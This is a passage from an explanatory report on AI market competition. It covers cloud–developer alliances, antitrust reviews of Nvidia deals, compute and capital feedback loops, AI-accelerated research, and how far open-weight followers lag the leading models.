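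Without the alliances, the cloud companies might also have built more of their own models. Executives at one of them agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a partner. An alliance can therefore remove one potential competitor while strengthening another. Amazon and Microsoft have since released their own models, so the alliances may have mostly delayed their entry as competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the strongest developers in the market. On balance, the early alliances probably gave customers more choice among frontier models.

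That is weaker evidence about later alliances. A second startup has less to offer a cloud provider that already gets technical knowledge and demand forecasts from its first partner. Amazon's next major partner was OpenAI, and Microsoft's was Anthropic. These partnerships made both developers less dependent on any one supplier, but they did not bring a new competitor to the frontier.

### What the authorities have decided

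Officials have gathered a lot of information about the alliances but have rarely ruled on whether they harm competition.

The FTC's staff report of January 2025 lists three areas to watch: access to compute and talent, switching costs, and the sharing of sensitive information. The staff say that judging the effects on competition would require evidence from other companies and is beyond the report's scope. They take no position on whether anyone broke the law and note that partnerships can be preferable to mergers.

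Two of the commissioners thought even this went too far. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, welcomed the new facts about the contracts but dissented from the section on possible harms. She argued that the agency should act carefully because its decisions affect companies' incentives and America's lead in AI. Andrew Ferguson joined her statement and became the FTC's chairman three days later.

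The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that it could not review any of the same three alliances as a merger. Under UK law, it can review a deal only if the investor gains at least "material influence" over the company and the deal is large enough. In September 2024, the CMA found that the alliance between Amazon and Anthropic was too small, since Anthropic had UK sales of no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too low. That November, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never gone on to control it, so there was no new merger to review.

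The CMA therefore never ruled on whether these alliances harm competition. Anthropic's sales have since grown so much that the company would probably be large enough for the CMA to review a new deal, but the CMA would still have to find that the investor had gained influence.

According to press reports, the FTC also opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024 that covers its cloud and AI businesses. The inquiry had not led to a public case by July 2026, when Sharma called the reported scrutiny a step in the right direction.

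Nvidia faces more investigations. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nvidia says the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and promises to keep it open to the whole industry. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Many open-weight developers reach their users through the site, so its owner could affect competition between models. Nvidia might, for example, make models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* expects the site's neutrality between chip makers to become the main issue.

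The Justice Department was already investigating Nvidia's conduct more broadly. NDTV reports that officials have looked into whether customers could get more of its scarce AI chips by also buying its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip startup. That would let Nvidia use its strong position in one market to win sales in another. The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law, and the investigation may end without a case. The purchase should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it.

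European officials are also examining Nvidia's promise of neutrality, according to Bologa, and ten civil society groups have asked them to investigate the purchase. But the European Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies involved each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's total revenue is only about $150 million a year.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, may determine how easily the Commission can get around a court ruling that limited its ability to review small deals. Italy used a special power to call in the deal and then referred it to Brussels. Weil's *Catch Me If You Can* explains that the Commission encouraged such referrals after the ruling. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai*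 warned that Nvidia could tie the software to its own chips and deny it to competing chip makers. The Commission found no competition concerns and approved the deal without conditions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*.

Nvidia still sued, arguing that the Commission should not have reviewed the deal. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, heard the case in March 2026 (MLex, 2026, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*) and is due to rule on December 16. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal. An Irish official warns that several national authorities might then have to examine the same deal at different times (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). France would be an obvious candidate to review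 the Hugging Face deal, since half of the company's staff reportedly work in Paris (Euronews, 2026, *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty*). The French competition authority is separately investigating Nvidia and in July described that investigation as almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

European law gives officials more room than American law to act against companies that shut out rivals. In July 2026, the EU's highest court upheld a €4.125 billion fine on Google for restrictive Android contracts. Mondaq's *Google Android* explains that the Commission only had to show that the contracts were capable of excluding competitors, and did not have to establish what would have happened without them. In September, the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block a merger that would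 have raised a dominant company's market share by less than one percentage point. According to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026), it was enough that the merger would entrench the company's position. Lawyers could use similar reasoning against Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

Jing notes that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that a monopolist can break the law by ending profitable business with a competitor. But a 2004 decision narrowed that rule. A developer that Nvidia refused to supply would now have to show that Nvidia gave up profitable sales and could only have done so to harm a competitor. That would be especially hard to show in a shortage, when Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else without losing profit.

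### Remedies and the case for waiting

Governments could require cloud providers and chip makers to treat customers equally. This would address favoritism directly, but someone would have to decide what equal treatment means when there isn't enough compute for everyone. A developer's ten-year contract helps finance a data center more than a startup's three-month contract does, so charging the developer less can be fair. The rule could also make alliances less attractive to cloud providers, since priority access is part of what they sell to partners.

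Limits on exclusivity would be simpler to enforce. But OpenAI has already negotiated its way out of the strictest terms with Microsoft, and a ban on exclusive contracts would not affect the take-or-pay commitments that keep customers from switching providers. Officials could shorten those commitments or let developers resell capacity they don't need. However, lenders rely on the commitments when they finance data centers, so shorter contracts might mean fewer data centers.

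Sharma favors unwinding cloud companies' stakes in developers. He argues that the stakes weaken competition and could spread losses through the economy if the AI boom ends badly. He points to a section of the US merger guidelines on minority stakes, under which officials consider whether an investor gains influence, competes less hard or sees confidential information. US agencies are reviewing whether some minority investments should keep their exemption from merger filings, according to the National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026).

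Selling the shares could backfire if the supply contracts stayed in place. In the cloud example, the provider's stake made it unprofitable to cut off the developer during a shortage. Without the stake, cutting off the developer would be profitable if even a few customers moved to the provider's own model. An order to sell would work better if the provider also had to keep supplying the developer.

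Interoperability would make it easier for developers to switch suppliers, because they could move models and data between clouds and run the same software on different chips. Anthropic has largely solved this problem for itself, so common standards would mainly help smaller developers. Azoulay and colleagues suggest going further by dividing up complementary assets or giving many firms shared access to them, though they expect strong political opposition. They also think a large company could make the market more open by giving models away to weaken its competitors, as Meta was then doing.

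Goldstein and Salib would do "nothing, at least for now" about market power among developers. They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Goldstein and Salib take that work to show that innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to keep improving, but not so much that they can't profit from their improvements. About four firms at the frontier, with cheaper models close behind, might be near the ideal. The leaders could earn high profits for a few months before having to innovate again.

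They mainly oppose utility-style regulation, in which the government sets prices and quality. They would also let the companies keep their profits instead of distributing them to users, because the companies are spending that money on research. They are more open to measures that increase competition, but doubt that public money for new entrants would achieve much.

This is a weaker argument for leaving the alliances alone. Goldstein and Salib analyze only the market for models, and they consider the markets for chips and cloud services substantially more concentrated. Their case also depends on followers quickly matching the leaders. Followers need chips and data centers to do that, so protecting their access to compute would support the competition that Goldstein and Salib expect to limit the leaders' profits.

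## Whether capital, compute and power reinforce a lead

Even if suppliers treated every developer equally, the richest one could buy the most compute. It could use that compute to build a better model, earn more and buy even more compute. This loop clearly helps the leading developers stay ahead of newcomers. There is much less evidence that it lets one leader pull away from the others, and a slump could reverse it.

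### Why a loop need not widen a lead

Compute improves models, better models earn more revenue, and that revenue, along with money from confident investors, pays for more compute. This loop increases a lead only if the three effects are strong enough in combination.

Suppose a leader has twice as much compute as its rival, its model is 15% better as a result, and both companies spend the same share of revenue on compute. If customers care a lot about quality, the better model might earn 2.3 times as much as the rival's. The leader then buys 2.3 times as much compute for the next round, and its lead grows. If the better model earns only 1.74 times as much, the leader stays ahead but its lead shrinks.

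A compute ratio of R becomes R^k after one round, where k is the product of the strengths of the three links. In the example, the link from compute to quality has a strength of 0.2, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. The link from revenue to compute has a strength of 1. The link from quality to revenue has a strength of 6 in the first case, which makes k 1.2, and 4 in the second, which makes k 0.8.

| Leader's compute relative to its rival's | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
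|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| k = 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| k = 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.25 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured k for AI developers. The formula leaves out money from investors, which can help a rival catch up. If the leader earns $50 billion, its rival earns $25 billion and each raises another $50 billion, the leader can spend only a third more than its rival.

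In this model, the leader can never fall behind, whatever the value of k. In reality, OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and nearly three times its revenue that year, but Anthropic overtook it in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Anthropic's success with coding agents apparently mattered more than OpenAI's head start in compute.

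### Who can raise money

Anthropic and its founders raised $107.3 billion in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. That includes the $26 billion private sale to partners and about $2 billion for the founders' shares. The company's part, around $105 billion before fees, would cover 18 months of its spending commitments at the rate due in the year to September 2027, but only 12% of the total.

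When Anthropic raised this money, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale and paid $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

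OpenAI does not plan to list its shares before 2027. Pejic doubts that a listing would value the company anywhere near the $1.25 trillion it last sought from private investors. A lower valuation makes capital more expensive. To raise $100 billion, OpenAI would have to sell new investors 8% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but 16% at half that valuation.

Anthropic's access to the stock market is an advantage, but OpenAI, its main rival, can raise money without a listing. OpenAI closed a $122 billion private funding round in spring 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #162*. That is more than Anthropic raised in November, and enough to cover more than two years of OpenAI's operating losses at their third-quarter rate.

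Google can pay for AI out of its advertising and cloud profits, but these have limits. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, a critical opinion piece, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $9.1 billion more than it brought in, its second straight quarter of negative free cash flow.

Google, one of Anthropic's strongest competitors, also benefits when Anthropic does well. At the listing price, Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion and Amazon's 14.7% stake $159 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. If Anthropic pulled further ahead, Google could sell some of its stake to pay for catching up.

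Smaller companies have a harder time borrowing. Anthropic's junior debt trades at a yield of about 8.5%, according to Mowshowitz, even though its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Common Dreams cites 16% for CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. At those rates, annual interest on $10 billion of debt would be $850 million and $1.6 billion, respectively. A startup with no revenue may not be able to borrow at all.

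A developer's access to capital can also change faster than its bills. In the months before Anthropic's listing, estimates of the company's value ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. Its shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell to around $82 within days and passed $110 on December 1. A developer that relies on selling shares could raise much less money just as its payments for compute fall due.

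### Buying compute ahead of demand

A leader's higher sales bring more compute only after a delay. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and competitors can improve their models in the meantime.

The delay also makes the loop look stronger when sales surge. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that this ratio fell in the third quarter as computing costs rose by $5 billion. If costs rose by that amount from the second quarter, the ratio fell to about $1.60. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but the loop would weaken if each extra dollar of compute kept bringing in less revenue.

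Anthropic has used its success to reserve far more capacity. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It has since added about $245 billion, including leases.

Such orders do more harm to competitors when chips are scarce. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. But growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

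Suppose a developer buys 20 of the 100 units of computing power on sale this year. If supply grows 2.5-fold, the developer must buy 50 units next year to keep the same share. That leaves 200 units for everyone else, twice this year's supply. Rapid growth therefore makes it hard to gain lasting control of the market with a single round of orders.

But compute spending has been growing even faster at the leading developers, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Unless they now get less computing power per dollar, both are taking a growing share of new supply. This is the best evidence that the compute link favors a few developers, though at least two of them benefit.

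Booked computing capacity does not always arrive. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside lenders and might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if they lost that funding.

### Electricity and the grid

A large data center may need new power lines and even new power plants. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch. That is about as much as 710,000 American homes use.

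The American utilities NextEra and Dominion, which want to merge, say they have more than 130,000 megawatts of large projects in prospect. That much power would supply about 137 data centers the size of Colossus 2. Sharma considers this demand speculative. Many of these projects may never open, but they can still delay others if grid operators cannot tell which customers are serious.

A long wait for power would leave a newcomer far behind in a market that grows this fast. Suppose it applies for a connection today and gets electricity in four years, while chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. By then, the industry would be buying 39 times as much computing power a year as it does now. A company with a connected site could start much sooner, and could later replace its chips with newer ones that do more work with the same electricity.

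The five technology companies that own most of the world's AI chips probably control most of the sites with power connections, though they may rent some of the buildings. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly depend on sites that others control, so a power shortage helps companies that may not have the best models. SpaceX, for example, rents compute to Anthropic while its own models trail.

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers and other large electricity users, according to IBTimes UK. The effect on competition will depend on the new rules. Shorter waits for a grid connection would help newcomers most, because established companies already have sites. Requiring large deposits from applicants would discourage speculative applications but also favor companies with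 more cash.

Rules on who pays for grid upgrades involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the upgrades its data centers need, to bring new power generation online and to use less power when demand peaks. It is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers. If regulators required every developer to make such promises, other electricity customers would be better protected, but startups would need even more money before their first sale.

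### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can also use its best models to build the next ones. If it keeps those models to itself, competitors cannot buy this advantage, so its lead could widen even when everyone has access to the same chips.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusions, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

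METR thinks about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

The estimate relies partly on an index of tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

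Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. AI can speed up part of a job without speeding up the rest. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 12 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.85 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, speaking for himself and not for METR, also cautions against treating a large increase in code as an equally large increase in research.

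Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon, a particularly strong model, to more compute and organizational investment. Google assessed itself with its own index, so the results are hard to compare with METR's. In November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google may be getting the same benefit a little later than Anthropic.

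How much a leader gains from faster research depends heavily on whether its competitors speed up too. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. After a year, the rival would need 18 months to reach the leader's new position. If both double their pace, the gap stays the same, but the rival can cover it in three months instead of six. Faster research across the industry would therefore shorten the time customers wait for a rival to match the leader.

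Several developers seem to be improving their models faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason through problems improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and compute per answer, because developers began using more of both at about the same time.

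So far, Anthropic's faster research has not given it a clear lead among public models. Its best tied with OpenAI's on Epoch's index in late 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter. It may be further ahead among unreleased models, since METR identified three that finished training between July and October, but outsiders cannot compare the companies' best internal models.

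Anthropic clearly thinks others could use what it has learned. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Researchers can also take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Anthropic has recently gained from such moves. Google assigned John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to a team trying to catch up in coding agents, and within months he left for Anthropic with two colleagues, Turing Post reports.

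An agreement to slow down could also stop a lead from growing. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If every developer stopped at the same level of capability, followers could catch up while the leader waited.

### When more compute does not produce better models

Anthropic is among the largest buyers of compute, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, rather than more compute, had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that the IT之家 article *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* describes as advancing the frontier.

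Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
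| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4o, predicts text much better and scores 10 points higher. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, mainly because OpenAI used reinforcement learning. Kaplan says this can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but these results show that how a developer uses its compute can matter more than how much it puts into pretraining. Pretraining may be regaining importance. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since.

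A training run of 10^26 operations is small for a frontier developer. Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, around 40% of its rated maximum, they could finish the run in two and a half days. A rival with a twentieth as many chips would need about seven weeks, so its smaller fleet alone would not stop it from training such a model if it knew how.

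Finding better methods costs more than using them, because researchers need compute to test ideas and most of the ideas fail. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His evidence weakens the claim that the developer with the biggest training run wins, but does less to undermine the claim that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods sooner.

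Some of the largest spenders have nevertheless had poor results. Second Thoughts counted five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model by mid-2026, and judged that three had little to show for it. It blamed dysfunction and leadership changes for Meta's failure to produce a leading general-purpose model, though Meta has since released Muse Wonder. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Google had more. This record is hard to reconcile with Pejic's claim that cash often translates "linearly" into quality.

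Money seems necessary but not sufficient to compete at the frontier. This limits the number of contenders but gives none of them a secure lead.

### When demand falls short

The loop can also magnify a decline. Suppose a leader earns $100 billion a year and has promised to spend $80 billion on compute, while a smaller rival earns $50 billion and has promised $20 billion. If both lose 40% of their revenue, the leader is $20 billion short of its compute bill and the rival has $10 billion left over. The leader must then cut research, borrow or raise prices, any of which could lead it to lose more customers.

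Developers could lose revenue without losing customers, because they may have to cut prices. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes AI companies offering discounts of up to 75% in the summer of 2026. It interprets the discounts as a bet that the price war will be temporary and that the survivors will earn monopoly profits. But it argues that developers rarely get a chance to build a lead, and that when one does, rivals quickly catch up.

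Anthropic could survive a bad year or two. The money it held at the end of June, plus what it raised in November, would cover more than three years of compute at the 2027 rate, though its bills will rise after 2027. A longer slump could be more serious. *Of Miracles and Moats*, from the investment newsletter Not Boring, describes a scenario in which strong competition slows Anthropic's growth so much that its compute commitments force it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple.

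### What a bust would do to competition

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects an AI bust to make the industry more concentrated. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he compares AI with the American railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first.

Investment in data centers is on a similar scale to the railroad boom. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American data center spending from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63% of GDP a year. Railroad spending averaged 2.24% between 1870 and 1890. A financial crisis interrupted that boom in 1873, and a long depression followed. Businessmen also formed trusts in this period, alliances that could charge monopoly prices.

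Until recently, many investors thought AI was a safer investment because large technology companies were paying for much of it out of profits, according to Fortune (2026). The companies are now relying less on profits, and Persuasion puts the industry's new debt in 2026 at $570 billion.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 somewhat supports Wheeler's view. Anthropic sold shares above its planned price during the sell-off, while OpenAI has put off its listing. A deeper slump would probably increase the advantage of companies with cash. *Heads I win, tails you lose*, from the advocacy group AI Now Institute, argues that big technology companies can outlast their losses on AI and still gain in the long run, partly because developers need their cloud services.

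But the likely buyers could be in trouble too. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Sharma warns that such holdings could spread one firm's failure to the others. If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon and Google would lose money on their shares and might lose one of their largest cloud customers.

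A bust could instead help newcomers by making compute cheap. Smith points out in *AI Data Centers Are Not the Railroads of Today* that railroad tracks stayed useful for decades after their owners went bankrupt. Chips lose their value much faster. Suppose new chips do twice as much work per dollar every two years, and creditors sell old ones at 30% of their original price. Two-year-old chips are then a bargain, because the same computing power would cost 50% of that price to buy new. After four years, it would cost only 25%, which is less than the price of the used chips. Buildings and grid connections would keep their value longer, so a newcomer might gain more from those than from the chips.

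Cheap computing capacity would help newcomers only if they could raise the money to buy it and find customers. If lenders panicked while demand for AI stayed strong, compute would remain expensive and companies with cash could buy weaker rivals. If the industry had built far more capacity than customers wanted, both compute and AI services would be cheap. Newcomers would then have to compete with developers on take-or-pay contracts, who would owe the same amount whether or not they used their capacity and so would gain by selling answers at almost any price.

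The best case for newcomers would be a short slump that bankrupts data center builders but leaves demand mostly intact. Creditors would want new tenants quickly and might accept a startup. But if a large cloud company bought the sites, it would gain more control over who gets compute. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that a bust is unlikely to spread the benefits of AI as widely as past busts spread those of earlier technologies. It describes open-weight models as more promising, because people could keep using and improving them after a crash.

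## Whether followers can keep the market open

Open-weight models may limit the leaders' power even without a crash. Goldstein and Salib expect followers' cheap models to stop anyone from charging monopoly prices for long. They are largely right about older capabilities, which have become much cheaper, but at the frontier customers still pay several times as much for a somewhat better model.

### Why catching up could be cheap

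They argue first that models improve slowly with compute. If doubling performance takes 1,000 times as much compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still reach about 79% of the leader's performance.

Training methods also improve, so a given level of performance takes less compute each year. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch that this compute requirement halves every eight months. In their analogy, if the cost of laying railroad track had fallen this quickly in the 19th century, a competitor could have waited a few years, built its own line much more cheaply and undercut the original railroad.

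Goldstein and Salib conclude that followers turn each advance into a commodity. A leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its best model can do and no open-weight model can, and followers keep shrinking that set of tasks. They expect this to continue as long as performance rises slowly with compute and training methods keep improving.

### What a few months' wait saves

Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates faster progress, with the compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold a year. The table applies both rates to a model that originally cost $1 billion to train. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

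| Time since the original run | Cost halves every eight months | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | $595 million | $408 million |
| One year | $354 million | $167 million |
| Two years | $125 million | $28 million |

Some developers can afford $408 million far more easily than others. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends $408 million in less than four days. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, operates on a much smaller scale. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* mentions an abandoned deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia that would have cost Moonshot $150 million. Meta or Amazon could easily afford to be six months behind, but a startup might have to settle for being a year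 or more behind.

Staying close to the frontier costs more than catching up once. Suppose the cost of a frontier training run triples every year, about the rate Korinek and Vipra reported. A follower that stays six months behind would then pay $408 million for its first model, $1.2 billion for its next a year later and $3.7 billion the year after that. If its budget stayed flat, it would fall about 4.6 months further behind each year.

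### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Goldstein and Salib's main example is V3, which DeepSeek released in late 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, and DeepSeek put its training cost at just over $5 million, while GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. If costs fall sixfold a year, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $4.3 million by then, so V3's cost was low but not far from the trend.

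DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers much less than the full cost of developing V3. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか* (2026) explains that it comes from multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek may have paid more or less than that for the computing time, and the figure leaves out the rest of its research and development.

Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too. They add that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million, because DeepSeek has already done the research. That holds for V3, but a company that wants to match the next frontier model can't count on someone else publishing the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If a follower spent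 three times as much on experiments as on the final run, the $408 million model would cost about $1.6 billion in total.

In January 2025, DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several math and coding benchmarks. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. A week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day (Nicolas, 2026, *The moat is moot*).

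R1's success depended on the test. *How far behind are open models* finds that R1 took 4.3 months to match o1-preview, an early version of o1, on one measure. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* finds that open-weight models still hadn't matched o1-preview's advance on a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems after 11 months.

A follower also needs chips to serve its customers. Moonshot admitted that its Kimi K2 model was painfully slow after its release in July 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Publishing the model's parameters helps because companies with more chips can run the model for customers.

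### Copying methods and copying answers

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asks whether developers with so little compute could compensate by using it more efficiently.

Followers probably can't keep the market open by inventing better methods. The leaders have more compute for experiments and pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the breakthroughs Epoch considers notable, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

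Followers can copy methods from published papers, learn them from new employees or work them out for themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But leaders can copy followers too, especially followers that publish their work. And if training takes three months, a follower that learned all of a leader's methods on the day of release would still finish three months later.

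Distillation helps followers more. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can take fairly little text. Epoch says about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Small models lose a lot of R1's capability in the process. The table shows how versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, performed after training on R1's answers. Size means the number of active parameters, the ones used to process each token.

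| Model | Size | Math contest | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut the cost of the $408 million training run to a third, the follower would spend $136 million, less than Moonshot's abandoned chip deal. The follower would still have to do its own reinforcement learning to develop a broad ability to reason. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use.

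### How far behind the followers are

Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading models, depending on the test. Epoch AI measures the lag on its general index, and its *Open-weight models* adds results for cybersecurity and for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports one by its American counterpart, CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, looked at how long a task models can complete.

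| Source of estimate | What it tested | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | General capabilities | May | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | May | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese models | July | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September | 4.4 months |
| Epoch | Furniture assembly | September | 7 months |
| Epoch | Cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months |

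It isn't clear whether the lag has been growing. Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months in 2025 to 4 in 2026, but the UK institute's estimate fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. CAISI saw a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while a private index showed a fairly steady one.

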